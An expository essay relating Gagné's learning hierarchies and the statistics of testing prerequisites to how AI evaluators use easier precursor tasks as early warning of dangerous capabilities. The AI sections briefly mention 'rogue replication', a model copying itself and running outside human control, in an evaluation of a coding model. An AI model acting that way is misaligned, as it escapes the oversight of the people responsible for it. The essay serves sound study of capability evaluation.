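# Learning hierarchies in human teaching and the order in which AI models gain capabilities

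## What it means to say one skill must come before another

A learning hierarchy is a diagram that links each skill to the simpler skills a learner supposedly needs first. The American psychologist Robert Gagné proposed the idea in the early 1960s, and course designers have used it ever since to decide what to teach before what. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) for dangerous abilities make a similar assumption. They expect a model to pass certain easier tests some time before it can help anyone do serious harm, so they use those tests as a warning. There is evidence on whether the assumption holds for children and for AI models, but "must come before" has several meanings, and a pair of skills can fit one meaning but not another.

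Division is an example. In the Common Core standards, a list of school skills by grade that many US states follow, third-graders learn to multiply and divide within 100. By the end of that year, they should also know every product of two one-digit numbers from memory, according to the text on Achieve the Core, a website for teachers. In fourth grade, they divide numbers of up to four digits by a one-digit number (Common Core State Standards, 2022). A teaching guide from the Utah State Board of Education lists the third-grade work as "critical background knowledge" for what follows.

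Anyone who works through 852 ÷ 6 by the usual written method can see why pupils need small division facts before long division. Six goes into 8 once, leaving 2. The 2 joins the 5 to make 25, and six goes into 25 four times, leaving 1. The 1 joins the final 2 to make 12, and six goes into 12 twice, so the answer is 142. Each step is a small division, and a pupil who has to count on her fingers every time will be slow and will probably lose her place. According to Education Week (2023), cognitive scientists also say that a pupil who recalls the small facts automatically keeps her working memory, the little that a person can hold in mind at once, free for the harder parts of the problem.

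Single-digit division is the lower skill here, and multi-digit division is the higher one. A teacher whose class cannot yet do 35 ÷ 5 can reasonably conclude that nobody in it can do 852 ÷ 6. This inference, from failure on the lower skill to absence of the higher one, is the one that matters in AI testing.

### The same inference in AI testing

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Training sets the billions of adjustable numbers that its abilities depend on. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, checks each prediction against the fragment that followed, and shifts the numbers slightly to make the right fragment more likely. The later stages, called post-training, adapt the model with examples or rewards. For one 2025 model, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* model card lists web pages,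 computer code, images, audio and video as the pretraining material. Its post-training material included instructions paired with responses, and data on which responses people preferred. For a related model, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvement to post-training.

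Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and test them because they do not choose a model's abilities one at a time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement by AI safety researchers, points out that people often discover unexpected abilities only after release.

Evaluators worry most about dangerous capabilities, meaning those that could contribute to severe harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve companies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) names help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as the most common concerns. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model has such an ability or is getting close to it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the AI laboratory Google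 DeepMind, describes several kinds. Evaluators may quiz the model on specialist knowledge or have it attempt activities an attacker would need to carry out. They may also give it to volunteers and measure how far they get with its help on a difficult task.

All of these are proxy tasks, because no responsible evaluator will have a model build a weapon to test whether it can. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) accepts the need for proxies but warns that performance on them does not always predict what happens in real situations.

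Some stand-ins, called precursor tasks, are also deliberately easier than the real thing. Evaluators expect models to pass them before reaching a dangerous capability. For instance, an evaluator worried about break-ins to a well-defended company network might have a model attack a practice computer with one known flaw. If the model fails, the evaluator concludes that breaking into the defended network is still some way off, just as the teacher did about 852 ÷ 6.

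METR reasoned much like this in November 2025 about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. It estimated that the model could finish, half the time, software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. Partly for that reason, METR judged the model a low-risk step up from its predecessors, both for automating AI research and for "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside human control. METR used the limit on a harmless skill, finishing programming tasks of about three hours, as evidence about harmful ones.

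### Four claims in one word

A teacher who calls single-digit division a prerequisite, or an evaluator who calls the practice computer a precursor, may mean any of four things.

| Claim | Meaning | In the division example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Nobody has the higher skill without the lower one | No pupil who fails 35 ÷ 5 can do 852 ÷ 6 |
| Transfer | Having the lower skill makes the higher one easier to learn | Pupils who know their division facts pick up the written method faster |
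| Order | Learners acquire the lower skill earlier | Pupils can do 35 ÷ 5 before they can do 852 ÷ 6 |
| Lead time | The gap between the two acquisitions is long enough to detect and act on | Pupils can do 35 ÷ 5 months before 852 ÷ 6, so a test at mid-year gives the teacher useful notice |

An exception is a learner, or a model, that has the higher skill and lacks the lower one. One genuine exception refutes the necessity claim as worded here. The transfer claim is usually a claim about typical learners, and can survive a good many. (Telling a genuine exception from a careless slip on a test takes some statistics.)

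Many arithmetic skills speed learning without being strictly necessary. The Colorado Department of Education's *Lesson and Assessments* for long division calls for fluent recall of multiplication and division facts through 10 before the first session, but it also provides for pupils who lack that fluency to use a calculator or a multiplication table. The National Academies' *Developing Proficiency with Whole Numbers*, a chapter from a 2001 report on how children learn mathematics, describes another way around a lack of fluency. To divide 3,129 by 46 with the standard method, a pupil must work out exactly how many 46s go into 312. She can instead subtract whatever multiples of 46 she finds easy. She might take away fifty 46s (2,300), then ten (460), then five (230), then three (138), which leaves 1, so the answer is 68 remainder 1.

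Whether the pupil with the multiplication table is an exception depends on how the lower skill is worded. She is an exception if the skill is "recalls division facts from memory", but not if it is "has some means of finding a small quotient", because the table is her means. The broad wording preserves the necessity claim, but almost every pupil meets it, so a teacher would rarely learn anything from testing it. Evaluators of AI models face the same trade-off. If they describe a precursor so broadly that no model could do without it, current models have probably had it for years.

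One skill can also be necessary for another without being learned first. Suppose a pupil learns to divide by subtracting multiples, and practises on large numbers from the start. The same procedure also lets her work out 56 ÷ 8, so nobody who learns this way can do large divisions but not small ones, even though the small ones did not come first. In a recorded talk on learning hierarchies, Gagné stated the necessity claim in its strongest form, saying that a prerequisite is a skill whose absence would make learning the new one "impossible". But he added that a bright student may skip some of the intermediate skills "by learning them all together" with the higher one. The National Academies chapter makes a similar point about place value, the understanding that the 3 in 312 stands for three hundreds. Pupils have great difficulty becoming fluent in multi-digit arithmetic without it, but they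 need not master it before they begin and can build up both at once.

A timetable can easily produce the reverse case, in which one skill comes before another without being necessary for it. *Learning Hierarchy Prerequisites Analysis*, by Jonassen, Tessmer and Hannum, gives as a general rule that learners acquire the lowest skills on the chart before the higher ones. A survey of American ten-year-olds would no doubt support this for division, since schools teach basic division facts in third grade and long division in fourth. It would also find that nearly all of them could read a clock before they could do long division, though nobody thinks reading a clock is a prerequisite. An order that the curriculum imposes is weak evidence about what would happen to learners outside it.

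The order claim leaves open the lead time, or how much earlier the lower skill must be learned. Gagné remarked in the same talk that a learner may have picked up the lower skill years ago or "just minutes ago", and either would do for his purposes. A child who masters 35 ÷ 5 on Monday and 852 ÷ 6 on Tuesday fits the order claim, but a teacher who tests only on Fridays won't see the gap between them.

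Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found that two signals can predict the order in which training runs gain an ability equally well, yet differ greatly in how much warning they give. He trained 30 copies of a very small language model under identical settings, varying only the random element in each run, and recorded when each copy learned to continue a repeated passage by looking back at its first appearance. One signal was that a part of the model started to attend to the immediately preceding fragment of text. The other was that the model's overall prediction error fell below a set level. Both ranked the 30 runs almost perfectly by when the ability would arrive, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But the internal signal gave a median of 975 training steps' notice, about 15 percent of the run, while the error signal gave 50 and in at least one run came slightly late.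 The models were tiny, and the ability was a simple one whose mechanism researchers already understood, so the 15 percent is no guide to how much notice to expect with a large model.

### What teaching needs and what early warning needs

Teachers mostly need the transfer claim. A teacher with thirty pupils and limited time wants the sequence that makes learning easiest for most of them. Phillips, an education researcher at the University of South Florida, quotes Gagné's description of a hierarchy as "the most probable expectation of greatest positive transfer" for a whole sample of learners, which allows for exceptions. Exceptions do little harm in a classroom, where a pupil who could have skipped a lesson sits through it and is bored. The teacher also finds out fairly soon whether the sequence worked, when the class's long division is marked. If some pupils are weak on basic arithmetic facts,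 the National Academies chapter recommends working on both skills together, and notes that long calculations give practice in short ones.

Transfer matters much less to an evaluator looking for early warning. The ability to break into a practice computer can serve as her warning as long as no model learns to attack a defended network first, whether or not the one skill helps a model learn the other. She may still want to know why the two should go together, since an explanation is her best ground for expecting the pattern to hold in a model nobody has tested yet.

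So she relies on the necessity claim, and some writers on AI policy state it outright. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines precursory capabilities as smaller components that a model "needs to have" to unlock more advanced ones. The necessity claim justifies concluding that a model lacks the dangerous capability when it fails the easier test. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also relies on what a model lacks. It defines its critical levels as the minimal capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm, and it considers a model below them acceptable to develop and release because it should lack what a serious contribution to harm requires.

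Exceptions to a hierarchy are more serious for an evaluator of AI models than for a teacher. Suppose that nineteen of the twenty models that eventually acquire some dangerous capability pass the precursor task well beforehand. A teacher would be happy with a hierarchy that reliable, but the evaluator would get no warning about the twentieth model, which a company may already have released to millions of people by the time it gains the capability. The evaluator can reduce this risk by watching several precursor tasks, so that a model would have to skip all of them to escape notice, but that helps only if the models that skip one are not the same models that skip the others.

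The opposite error is less serious because it doesn't cause evaluators to miss a dangerous capability. A model that passes the precursor task may never acquire the dangerous capability, and Howe produced such cases deliberately. He built an artificial language in which the internal signal was useful on its own, and trained ten models that could not learn the copying ability. The signal appeared in all ten. False alarms like these waste evaluators' time, and enough of them will lead people to ignore the test.

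If a higher skill requires a lower one, the lower skill arrives no later than the higher one, but the two may arrive together. For early warning, the lower skill must also arrive far enough ahead for developers to act. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first version of its framework, it promised to run its tests often enough "that we have notice before that threshold is reached". Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs two months to put safeguards in place. If a model acquires the lower skill the day after a test, the developer might not find out for three months, so the gap between the two skills must be at least five months. The 2026 framework calls this margin a "safety buffer" and allows for more frequent tests or different alert thresholds if faster progress makes it inadequate.

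The evaluator also finds it harder than the teacher to discover that she was wrong. A teacher can safely set long division as homework, so she will eventually notice if a pupil can do it without knowing the small facts. An evaluator usually cannot set the dangerous task itself, so she can only check her proxy against other proxies. A model may also fail a test of a skill it has because the evaluator's prompts and tools did not bring the skill out. *The Singapore Consensus* concludes that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that reliable testing before release has become harder.

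## How Gagné built a learning hierarchy

Gagné started with the final skill he wanted learners to have and worked backwards. He asked what a person would already have to be able to do in order to learn that skill from instructions alone. Then he asked the same question about each answer until he reached things his learners could already do.

### Military training

The practice of breaking a job into parts before teaching it owes a lot to the armed forces. According to Curry, Johnson and Peacock's *Robert Gagné and the Systematic Design of Instruction*, the United States had little time to train more than 16 million troops in the Second World War, many of them for technology that had changed drastically since the First. Gagné was working on his doctorate in psychology when the war began. The army assigned him to a research unit, where he gave and scored aptitude tests for selecting aviation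 cadets. Afterwards he ran a laboratory on perceptual and motor skills at the Air Force's research center for personnel and training.

Psychologists of the time knew a good deal about how people memorize pairs of words and how rewards strengthen a response, but this didn't help military instructors decide what a radar mechanic should learn first. In a 1962 article on military training, Gagné advised trainers to rely on task analysis instead. This meant breaking a job into its component tasks, making sure that trainees master each one, and arranging the components so that learning one helps with the next.

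A learning hierarchy applies similar advice to school subjects. The components of a job are things the worker does on the job, such as setting a dial, while the lower skills in a hierarchy are those a person needs in order to learn the higher one. Some of these lower skills may have no obvious connection with the subject.

### Working down from the final task

Gagné's first hierarchy came out of disappointing results with a teaching program. In 1961 he and a colleague, Brown, published a study of programmed instruction, which leads learners through a topic in small steps with a question at each. The program taught learners to construct formulas for the sums of number series, and some got much more out of it than others. Gagné suspected that the weaker learners lacked particular skills that the program required at various points but did not teach. In *Learning Hierarchies*, Gagné (1968) recalled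 that one could have attributed the difference to intelligence "and let it go at that".

The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, with the running total written under each term, shows what those skills might be.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row P: term | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Row Q: sum so far | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |

Each sum in row Q is one less than the term above it and to the right in row P. For example, 7 is one less than 8, and 15 is one less than 16. A learner who sees that each sum is the next term minus 1 can write the formula without adding anything up.

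Gagné asked what someone must already be able to do to learn this from verbal instructions, with no practice. This led him to nine lower skills, and he gave three as examples. The learner must be able to identify a number's place in a table by the letters of its row and column, and supply the missing number in an equation that mixes operations, such as 4 × 4 = 15 + ?. She must also be able to pick out numbers that form a pattern along lines at 90 or 45 degrees, like the diagonal from 15 up to 16.

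In a sketch with only these three, the top box is "writes a formula for the sum of a series". Lines run down from it to "completes equations with a missing number" and "picks out patterns in a table". Below the pattern box is "names a number's place by row and column", because a learner who cannot find column E of row P cannot follow an instruction to compare 15 with the number there. The analysis stops at that box if every learner in the group can already read a table this way. Otherwise, the teacher asks the question again.

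A mathematician would not list reading a grid among the ideas behind number series, and Gagné emphasized that the three skills had no logical connection with the subject. They came from what someone must do to work out a formula from a table. A different way of teaching the topic could therefore have different prerequisites. A student who derives the same formula by algebra, for instance, does not need diagonals. Gagné's diagram describes one route to the formula, and a learner who takes another route can write it without having several of the nine skills.

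The method can also start from two final tasks. For the addition of positive and negative integers, Gagné and his colleagues put two tasks at the top of the diagram. One was finding the sums, and the other was using the properties of the number system to show that the method of adding is valid. Some of the skills below them supported both tasks, and others only one.

### The first trials

Gagné tried out the number-series hierarchy on seven learners. He first tested each on the nine lower skills. Two had all nine but could not do the final task, and nobody lacked more than four. He then taught each learner any missing skills and gave verbal directions for the final task, without any practice on it. Six of the seven then constructed formulas for four series they had not seen before.

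In the first round of tests, any learner who could do a given skill could also do all the skills below it, so there were no exceptions to the necessity claim among the seven learners. Psychologists call a set of test items with this pattern a Guttman scale, after the social scientist Louis Guttman.

This was encouraging, but there were few chances for an exception to appear. If nobody lacked more than four skills, and the missing ones were always at the top, then all seven learners already had at least the lowest five. A learner can be an exception to a link only if he lacks the lower skill, so the results are no evidence of whether the bottom half of the diagram was in the right order. The success of six learners out of seven is also hard to interpret without a second group who received the same directions but no teaching of the missing skills, because some of the six might have succeeded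 without that teaching.

The next studies each tested a whole hierarchy during a single course of instruction. For each skill, the researchers compared the performance of learners who had the skill just below it with that of learners who did not. Gagné and Paradise (1961) studied solving algebraic equations and found very little transfer to higher skills among learners who lacked the lower ones. Gagné, Mayor, Garstens and Paradise (1962) did the same for adding integers, and also varied the instructional program to see how that affected achievement.

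For one link near the top of the integers diagram, the results were 73 percent and 9 percent. That is, 73 percent of the learners who had acquired the lower skill went on to achieve the final task, against 9 percent of those who had not. Gagné reported that every other comparison the researchers could make within the hierarchy came out the same way. (He also had an index for judging each link, which the next section explains.)

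These figures are strong evidence that the two skills are connected, but they do not show how. More than a quarter of those with the lower skill still failed the final task, so the lower skill was not enough by itself. About one in eleven of those without it succeeded, so it was not always necessary either, unless the test misjudged what those learners could do. The researchers also did not control who acquired the lower skill. Some learners acquired it from the program and others didn't, and those who did may have been quicker or more attentive, which would have helped them with the final task too. Gagné called the analysis "rather crude".

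Gagné and Bassler (1963), in *Study of retention of some topics of elementary nonmetric geometry*, worked with five groups of 16 sixth-graders on a task about sets of points, lines and curves. Nine weeks later, they measured how much the children had retained of the final task and the lower skills that contributed to it. The timing of a test matters for hierarchies because a child who used a lower skill to learn a higher one and then forgot the lower skill will look like an exception, even though she had it when she learned the higher one.

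Other researchers soon took up the procedure. Kingsley and Hall (1967) applied it to conservation, the understanding that the amount of water stays the same when it is poured into a glass of a different shape. They worked out the lower skills, tested each child on them and trained whichever ones were missing. Gagné considered the result a success, with substantial transfer to the final tasks.

### What Gagné predicted

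Psychologists often express transfer as a percentage. Suppose a child learns to spell "nation" and then tries "motion". Transfer is zero if knowing "nation" doesn't help her with "motion", and 100 percent if she can spell "motion" without further learning.

Many skills help a little with many others, and a diagram that included every such link would be useless. So Gagné included a lower skill only if it helped so much that the learner could acquire the higher one from verbal instructions, with no further practice. This put his predictions near the top of the percentage scale. Someone who has all the skills just below a box should need only an explanation, while someone who lacks one of them will usually fail, however good the explanation is.

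Gagné decided which skill went under which partly by using a general order that he thought held in any subject. A learner must be able to tell things apart before she can classify them, classify them before she can apply rules about them, and apply rules before she can combine them to solve a new problem. Curry and colleagues illustrate the first steps with everyday cases, such as telling a Phillips-head screwdriver from a flat-head one, or sorting music into pop, country and classical. Gagné admitted that this order was only a rough guide. A teacher could not use it to decide, for example, whether reading a table comes before or after completing an equation, since both are rules. He thought someone had to try the hierarchy out to settle such questions.

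He also expected some skills to help with others in ways that a diagram of the hierarchy would not show. A child who has learned that volume stays the same in rectangular containers, and then in cylindrical ones, will learn the same thing about irregular containers much faster. The first two skills are not below the third in the hierarchy, but they help because all three draw on many of the same lower skills.

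### Skills and facts

By 1968, Gagné had narrowed the theory. In his address as retiring president of the American Psychological Association's division for educational psychology, he said that a learning hierarchy was made up of intellectual skills, meaning things a person can do, and did not describe how people learn facts. He admitted he had been inconsistent about this.

He had changed his mind partly because of a failure. One of his students, with his help, had drawn up a hierarchy for teaching fourth-graders to forecast the weather from a chart laid over a map of the terrain. The entries looked plausible, but the teaching program based on them "didn't work". The children learned little, and there was almost no sign that any level helped with the next. Gagné concluded that the entries described what a child should know about the weather but left out what she would have to do with the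 chart. He suggested some replacements, such as systematically going through the effects of different factors on a mass of air, but said he did not yet have a satisfactory analysis.

Gagné developed the distinction most fully in *Learning Outcomes and Their Effects* (1984), where he treated intellectual skills as one of five kinds of things people learn, along with verbal information, ways of managing one's own thinking, movements and attitudes. A child who has only memorized that the plural of "dog" is "dogs" has a piece of information, while a child with the skill of forming plurals can apply it to a noun she has never met, such as "nib". He also thought people probably acquire the simplest rules all at once, like the rule for the sign of a product of two numbers, though he called the evidence weak. A diagram whose boxes stand for skills that a learner either has or lacks fits such rules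 well, but it fits long procedures less well because they become faster and less effortful over months of practice.

Gagné expected no fixed order for learning facts. A child need not learn which letters are vowels and which are consonants before she learns the rest of the alphabet. So even if his theory is right, it gives no reason to think that an AI model taking a quiz-style test must be able to answer one set of factual questions before another.

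### Other routes to the same skill

In 1968, Gagné asked whether every learner must acquire every lower skill to reach the final task, and he answered no. Some learners skip a step. Others bring in a skill from elsewhere, as when someone who is good at spotting patterns in number series uses that ability to sort patterns of letters. A few may combine skills in a way that nobody would have expected. The phrase that Phillips quotes, about the most probable expectation of transfer for a whole sample, comes from this passage. It describes the best prediction for a group of learners when a teacher knows only which relevant skills they start with.

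The 1968 article therefore contains the transfer claim and rejects the necessity claim, at least for individuals. In the recorded talk, however, Gagné said that learning a skill without its prerequisite was "impossible". He also implies this in the article when he compares the skills in a hierarchy to the subroutines of a computer program, which are small pieces of code that larger pieces call on. The larger pieces stop working if a subroutine is deleted, so by this comparison no learner could skip a skill. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the strong one is about skills that the higher skill directly uses, and the weak one is about the diagrams people draw, which may contain steps that only some learners use. But then a teacher cannot tell from a diagram which skills the higher skill directly uses.

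He also wasn't sure that a hierarchy should determine the order in which a course presents its topics, because adults in experiments had learned well from lessons in scrambled order. But he maintained that, whatever order a lesson followed, the skills people learned from it would support one another in the predicted way.

When Cox and Graham (1966) tested a proposed hierarchy for adding two-digit numbers, the order turned out to be wrong. They rearranged it, and the results fitted the new order. Gagné thought this was the right way to proceed. In his view, a failed prediction showed that the particular hierarchy was wrong, and it was unreasonable to conclude that all hierarchies were. That is fair for a single failure. But researchers who are free to rearrange a hierarchy after seeing the results can nearly always find an order that fits them, so the new order needs a test on new learners.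 And if they can dismiss every hierarchy that fails as not really a hierarchy, which is close to what Gagné did with the weather chart, no number of failures will count against the general idea.

### Starting from general ideas

Not everyone agreed that learners should build up from small skills. In 1959 Gagné attended a conference at Woods Hole, where scientists, mathematicians, psychologists and educators met in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. The psychologist Jerome Bruner wrote up the results in *The Process of Education*. He wanted schools to teach the fundamental ideas of a subject early, in a form that suits the child's age, and to return to them in more depth in later years. He suggested that teachers could teach any subject in an intellectually honest form to a child at any stage.

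David Ausubel, another American psychologist, recommended teaching from the general to the particular. Before a detailed passage about steel, for example, he would give students a short one on how metals differ from alloys, so that they had a general idea to relate the details to. Ausubel's *Educational Psychology* (1968) is mainly about how students learn meaningful material expressed in words and symbols. Gagné had largely excluded this kind of learning when he restricted hierarchies to skills, and he pointed to Ausubel as someone with a theory of it. Both could be right, since students might learn the history of a war by starting with an outline and long division by starting with small facts.

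The disagreement with Bruner is harder to resolve this way, because he had mathematics in mind too. A teacher who follows him might give a first-grader 84 counters and ask her to share them equally among six classmates. She can deal them out one at a time until each child has fourteen, years before she learns the division facts that a hierarchy would treat as prerequisites.

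## How a proposed prerequisite is tested

To find out whether one skill is a prerequisite for another, researchers must test the same learners on both, and comparing how many pass each test is not enough. For example, the psychologist David Elkind found that 70 percent of seven-year-olds understood that an object's mass stays the same when its shape changes, and 51 percent understood this about its weight. Lauren Resnick and Margaret Wang pointed out in the conference proceedings *Developments and Assessments in Educational Centers and Laboratories* (Educational Testing Service, 1969) that such percentages suggest an order but cannot show that every child follows it. The children who were right about weight may all have been right about mass too, which would mean there were no exceptions. But the 30 percent who were wrong about mass may all have been right about weight, which would mean 30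 exceptions in every hundred children.

When each learner takes both tests, she falls into one of four groups. She has both skills, only the lower one, only the higher one, or neither. The learners with only the higher skill are the exceptions. Gagné combined these counts into an index that he called the proportion of positive transfer:

proportion of positive transfer = (both + neither) ÷ (both + neither + higher only)

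A perfect link scores 1, and Gagné accepted links that scored at least 0.90. The formula leaves out learners who have only the lower skill because, as Phillips explains, they may have been badly taught but do not contradict the proposed order.

Here is the index for two pairs of skills, with invented results for 100 ten-year-olds. One pair is the division facts and long division. The other is reading a clock and spelling the word "friend", which are unrelated. Ninety percent of the children can read a clock, and the share who can spell "friend" is 90 percent both among those children and among the rest.

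| | Division facts (lower), long division (higher) | Reading a clock (lower), spelling "friend" (higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Both skills | 60 | 81 |
| Lower only | 25 | 9 |
| Higher only (exceptions) | 3 | 9 |
| Neither | 12 | 1 |
| Proportion of positive transfer | 72/75 = 0.96 | 82/91 = 0.90 |

Both pairs of skills pass the test. The division result reflects a real connection, since 71 percent of the children who know their division facts can do long division, compared with 20 percent of those who don't. The clock-reading pair passes only because clock reading is easy. Nearly all the children have both skills, and the index counts each of those children as evidence for the link.

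If two unrelated skills are equally common, the index is lowest when half the learners have each skill. Out of 100 learners, 25 would then have both skills, 25 only the first, 25 only the second, and 25 neither, so the index would be 50/75, or 0.67. *On Validating Learning Hierarchies* (Phillips and Kane, 1974) reports that Gagné expected chance to produce values between 0.25 and 0.50, which is too low for skills of equal difficulty.

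An easy skill paired with a hard one also scores high on the index. If 90 percent of children can read a clock and 40 percent can do long division, and the two are unrelated, only 4 children in 100 will be able to do long division but not read a clock, so the index is 42/46, or 0.91. If nobody has the higher skill, there can be no exceptions. An evaluator who applied the index to a dangerous capability that no current AI model has would get a perfect score for any precursor task that at least one model fails.

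### A random order that passed

Phillips and Kane showed that the problem arises with real pupils. They used Gagné's method to divide whole-number addition into 33 skills and wrote three questions for each. One skill was adding two-digit numbers where the ones add up to ten or more, as in 35 + 25. A pupil passed a skill by answering two of its three questions correctly.

They then made two versions of the test. One followed the planned order of skills. The other put the 16 skills from the lower half of the hierarchy first, in random order, and then the 17 from the upper half, also in random order, so that weaker pupils would not meet the hardest questions at the start. Whole classes from grades 3 to 6 took one version or the other, with 111 pupils taking each.

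For each version, Phillips and Kane calculated the index for every pair of neighboring skills. One link in the planned order scored below 0.90, at 0.84, compared with three in the random order, at 0.89, 0.84 and 0.78. The averages were 0.97 for the planned order and 0.96 for the random one, a difference that was not statistically significant. A researcher who applied Gagné's rule to the random order would have accepted nearly all of its links.

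The shuffling was only partial, since the easier half still came first, and Phillips and Kane recommended repeating the study with complete randomization. The result is still strong evidence against the index, because a good test of order should detect the scrambling of 16 skills. They attributed the problem to pupils who had mastered both skills in a pair or neither of them. For example, a pupil who can do all 33 kinds of addition fits every possible order. They concluded that such data "may be heavily laced with artifact" and that nobody had yet developed an adequate procedure for testing hierarchies from test results. By contrast, *Past and future research on learning hierarchies*, also published in 1974, proposed that research on whether hierarchies are valid was virtually at an end, because recent studies had supported them.

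Dropping the "both" and "neither" groups leaves the learners who have only one of the skills. For division, 25 have only the lower skill and 3 have only the higher. For clock reading and spelling, the counts are 9 and 9, so this comparison gives no reason to put either skill first. But the difference between these two counts always equals the difference between the numbers who pass each skill. For division, 85 pupils know the facts and 63 can do long division, a difference of 22, which is also 25 minus 3. So the comparison shows only which skill is easier. It would put clock reading well below long division, by 54 to 4.

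### Exceptions that chance would produce

Another early fix replaced Gagné's index with three ratios, which the researcher Henry Walbesser developed for an elementary science curriculum from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose staff required high values on all three. Phillips gives the formulas, and the values below are calculated from the invented results above.

| Ratio | Formula | What it is meant to measure | Division | Clock and spelling |
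|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | both ÷ (both + higher only) | Whether the results fit the proposed order | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Adequacy | both ÷ (both + lower only) | Whether the lower skills are sufficient | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Completeness | both ÷ (both + neither) | Whether the teaching worked | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The unrelated pair does better than division on two of the ratios and nearly as well on the third. For unrelated skills, consistency is the share of learners who have the lower skill, so a skill that 90 percent of learners have will score about 0.90 as the proposed prerequisite for any unrelated skill.

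John Carroll, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, corrected for this by dividing the correlation between two tests by the highest correlation that their pass rates allow. When the lower skill is the more common one, the result equals the proportion of exceptions expected by chance that are missing. In the division example, 15 children lack the facts and 63 percent of all the children can do long division, so about 9.5 exceptions would be expected if the skills were unrelated. There are 3, so the measure is 0.68. For clock reading and spelling, chance would produce 9 exceptions and there are 9, so the measure is zero.

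Carroll's measure therefore shows that clock reading and spelling are unrelated, which Gagné's index and Walbesser's ratios do not. But it cannot show that one skill depends on the other. When the measure was high enough, Carroll inferred a link and treated the test that more people passed as the prerequisite, so the direction of the link again depended only on which test was easier.

Mixing learners of different ages can also create an association between unrelated skills, because older pupils have had more schooling. For example, 20 percent of 100 third-graders and 90 percent of 100 sixth-graders might have each of two unrelated skills. Within each grade, having one skill makes no difference to the chance of having the other. In the combined group, however, 77 percent of pupils with one skill have the other, compared with 28 percent of pupils without the first, and Carroll's measure is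 about 0.5. Phillips and Kane deliberately tested four grades to get a wide range of ability, which is a sensible way to find pupils at every level but has this side effect.

### From single links to whole hierarchies

The measures so far apply to one link at a time. A Guttman scale, the pattern Gagné saw in his first seven learners, covers a whole chain of skills. If five skills form a perfect scale, a learner who has three of them must have the three lowest, so her score shows which skills she has. Only six of the 32 possible combinations of five skills fit the scale.

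Real learners never fit perfectly, so Guttman measured how closely they came with the coefficient of reproducibility:

reproducibility = 1 − (number of errors ÷ total number of responses)

An error occurs when a learner passes a higher test but fails a lower one. If 100 pupils each take five tests and make 40 errors in total, the coefficient of reproducibility is 1 − 40/500, or 0.92. Guttman suggested 0.90 as the lowest acceptable value. Cox and Graham reported 0.97 for their addition hierarchy after rearranging it.

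This coefficient is also easy to satisfy when tests are very easy or very hard. If everybody passes the test of the lower skill, for example, nobody can fail it and pass the higher one. Phillips and Kane obtained 0.94 for their planned order and 0.91 for the random one, so both would have counted as scales. Resnick and Wang ran into a similar problem when they tested kindergarten children on numbers before any formal teaching. Their analysis placed matching written numerals by sight below counting objects, but they suspected that this link arose because nearly all the children could match numerals. They left it out of their revised diagram, since they saw no reason why matching shapes should help a child to count. They were probably right, but they rejected a statistical result on their own judgment.

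A Guttman scale must also be a single chain, but most hierarchies branch. In Gagné's number-series example, completing equations and picking out patterns both lead to the final task, but neither is a prerequisite for the other. Some learners will have only the first skill and others only the second, so no single chain can fit them all. Resnick and Wang had to break one branching diagram of counting skills into five chains and analyze each. In *An Ordering Theoretic Analysis of the Sato Caution Indices*, Filmer (1992) cites education researchers Airasian and Bart's finding that it is hard to get a good scale with more than six or seven tasks.

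Airasian, Bart and Krus developed ordering theory to handle hierarchies that branch. For every pair of skills, the researcher counts the learners who have the second without the first. If these exceptions make up no more than a small share of all learners, the first skill counts as a prerequisite for the second. The skills count as equivalent if exceptions are rare in both directions, and as independent if they are common in both. The researcher then joins the links into a network that can branch.

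Researchers allow for exceptions because tests are unreliable. They usually set the allowance between 5 and 12 percent, by judgment, and the choice can change the result. In the invented example, 9 percent of the children can spell "friend" but not read a clock, and another 9 percent can do the reverse. At an allowance of 5 percent, the two skills count as independent. At 12 percent, they count as equivalent, as if they were the same ability.

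Small allowances for exceptions also add up along a chain. If up to 5 percent of learners have skill B without skill A, and up to 5 percent have C without B, then up to 10 percent may have C without A. After four links the figure could be 20 percent. A diagram may therefore be sound at every link and still be a poor guide to whether someone with the top skill also has the bottom one.

Ordering theory is no better than Gagné's index at telling a prerequisite from an easy skill. Filmer reports that Steven Wise found two questions of very different difficulty usually appear linked, whether or not they test the same ability. Questions of similar difficulty often appear unlinked even when they test the same ability. Wise and Tatsuoka recommended first using factor analysis, a statistical way of finding which questions tend to go together, and then looking for an order only within each group. Filmer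 gave a 40-question biology test to 354 students in six Malaysian schools and ordered the questions by a version of ordering theory. The result was almost identical to ranking them from easiest to hardest, which suggests how much difficulty can dominate the order.

### Slips and lucky guesses

Ordering theory allows for unreliable tests by tolerating some exceptions, but a better approach is to estimate how many of the apparent exceptions are mistakes. In the clock reading and spelling example, 81 of 100 children answer both questions correctly, 9 miss only the clock question, 9 miss only the spelling question, and 1 misses both. This could happen if one child in ten lacks each skill, or if all the children have both skills and make a careless slip on one question in ten. With a single question on each skill, nobody can tell which is the case.

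A second question on each skill would help distinguish a slip from a missing skill. A child who slipped on the first clock question will get the second one right nine times out of ten, while a child who cannot read a clock will usually miss both. White and Clark (1973), in *A test of inclusion which allows for errors of measurement*, used this kind of information to test directly the hypothesis that everyone who has the higher skill also has the lower one. They derived formulas for tests with two or three questions per skill.

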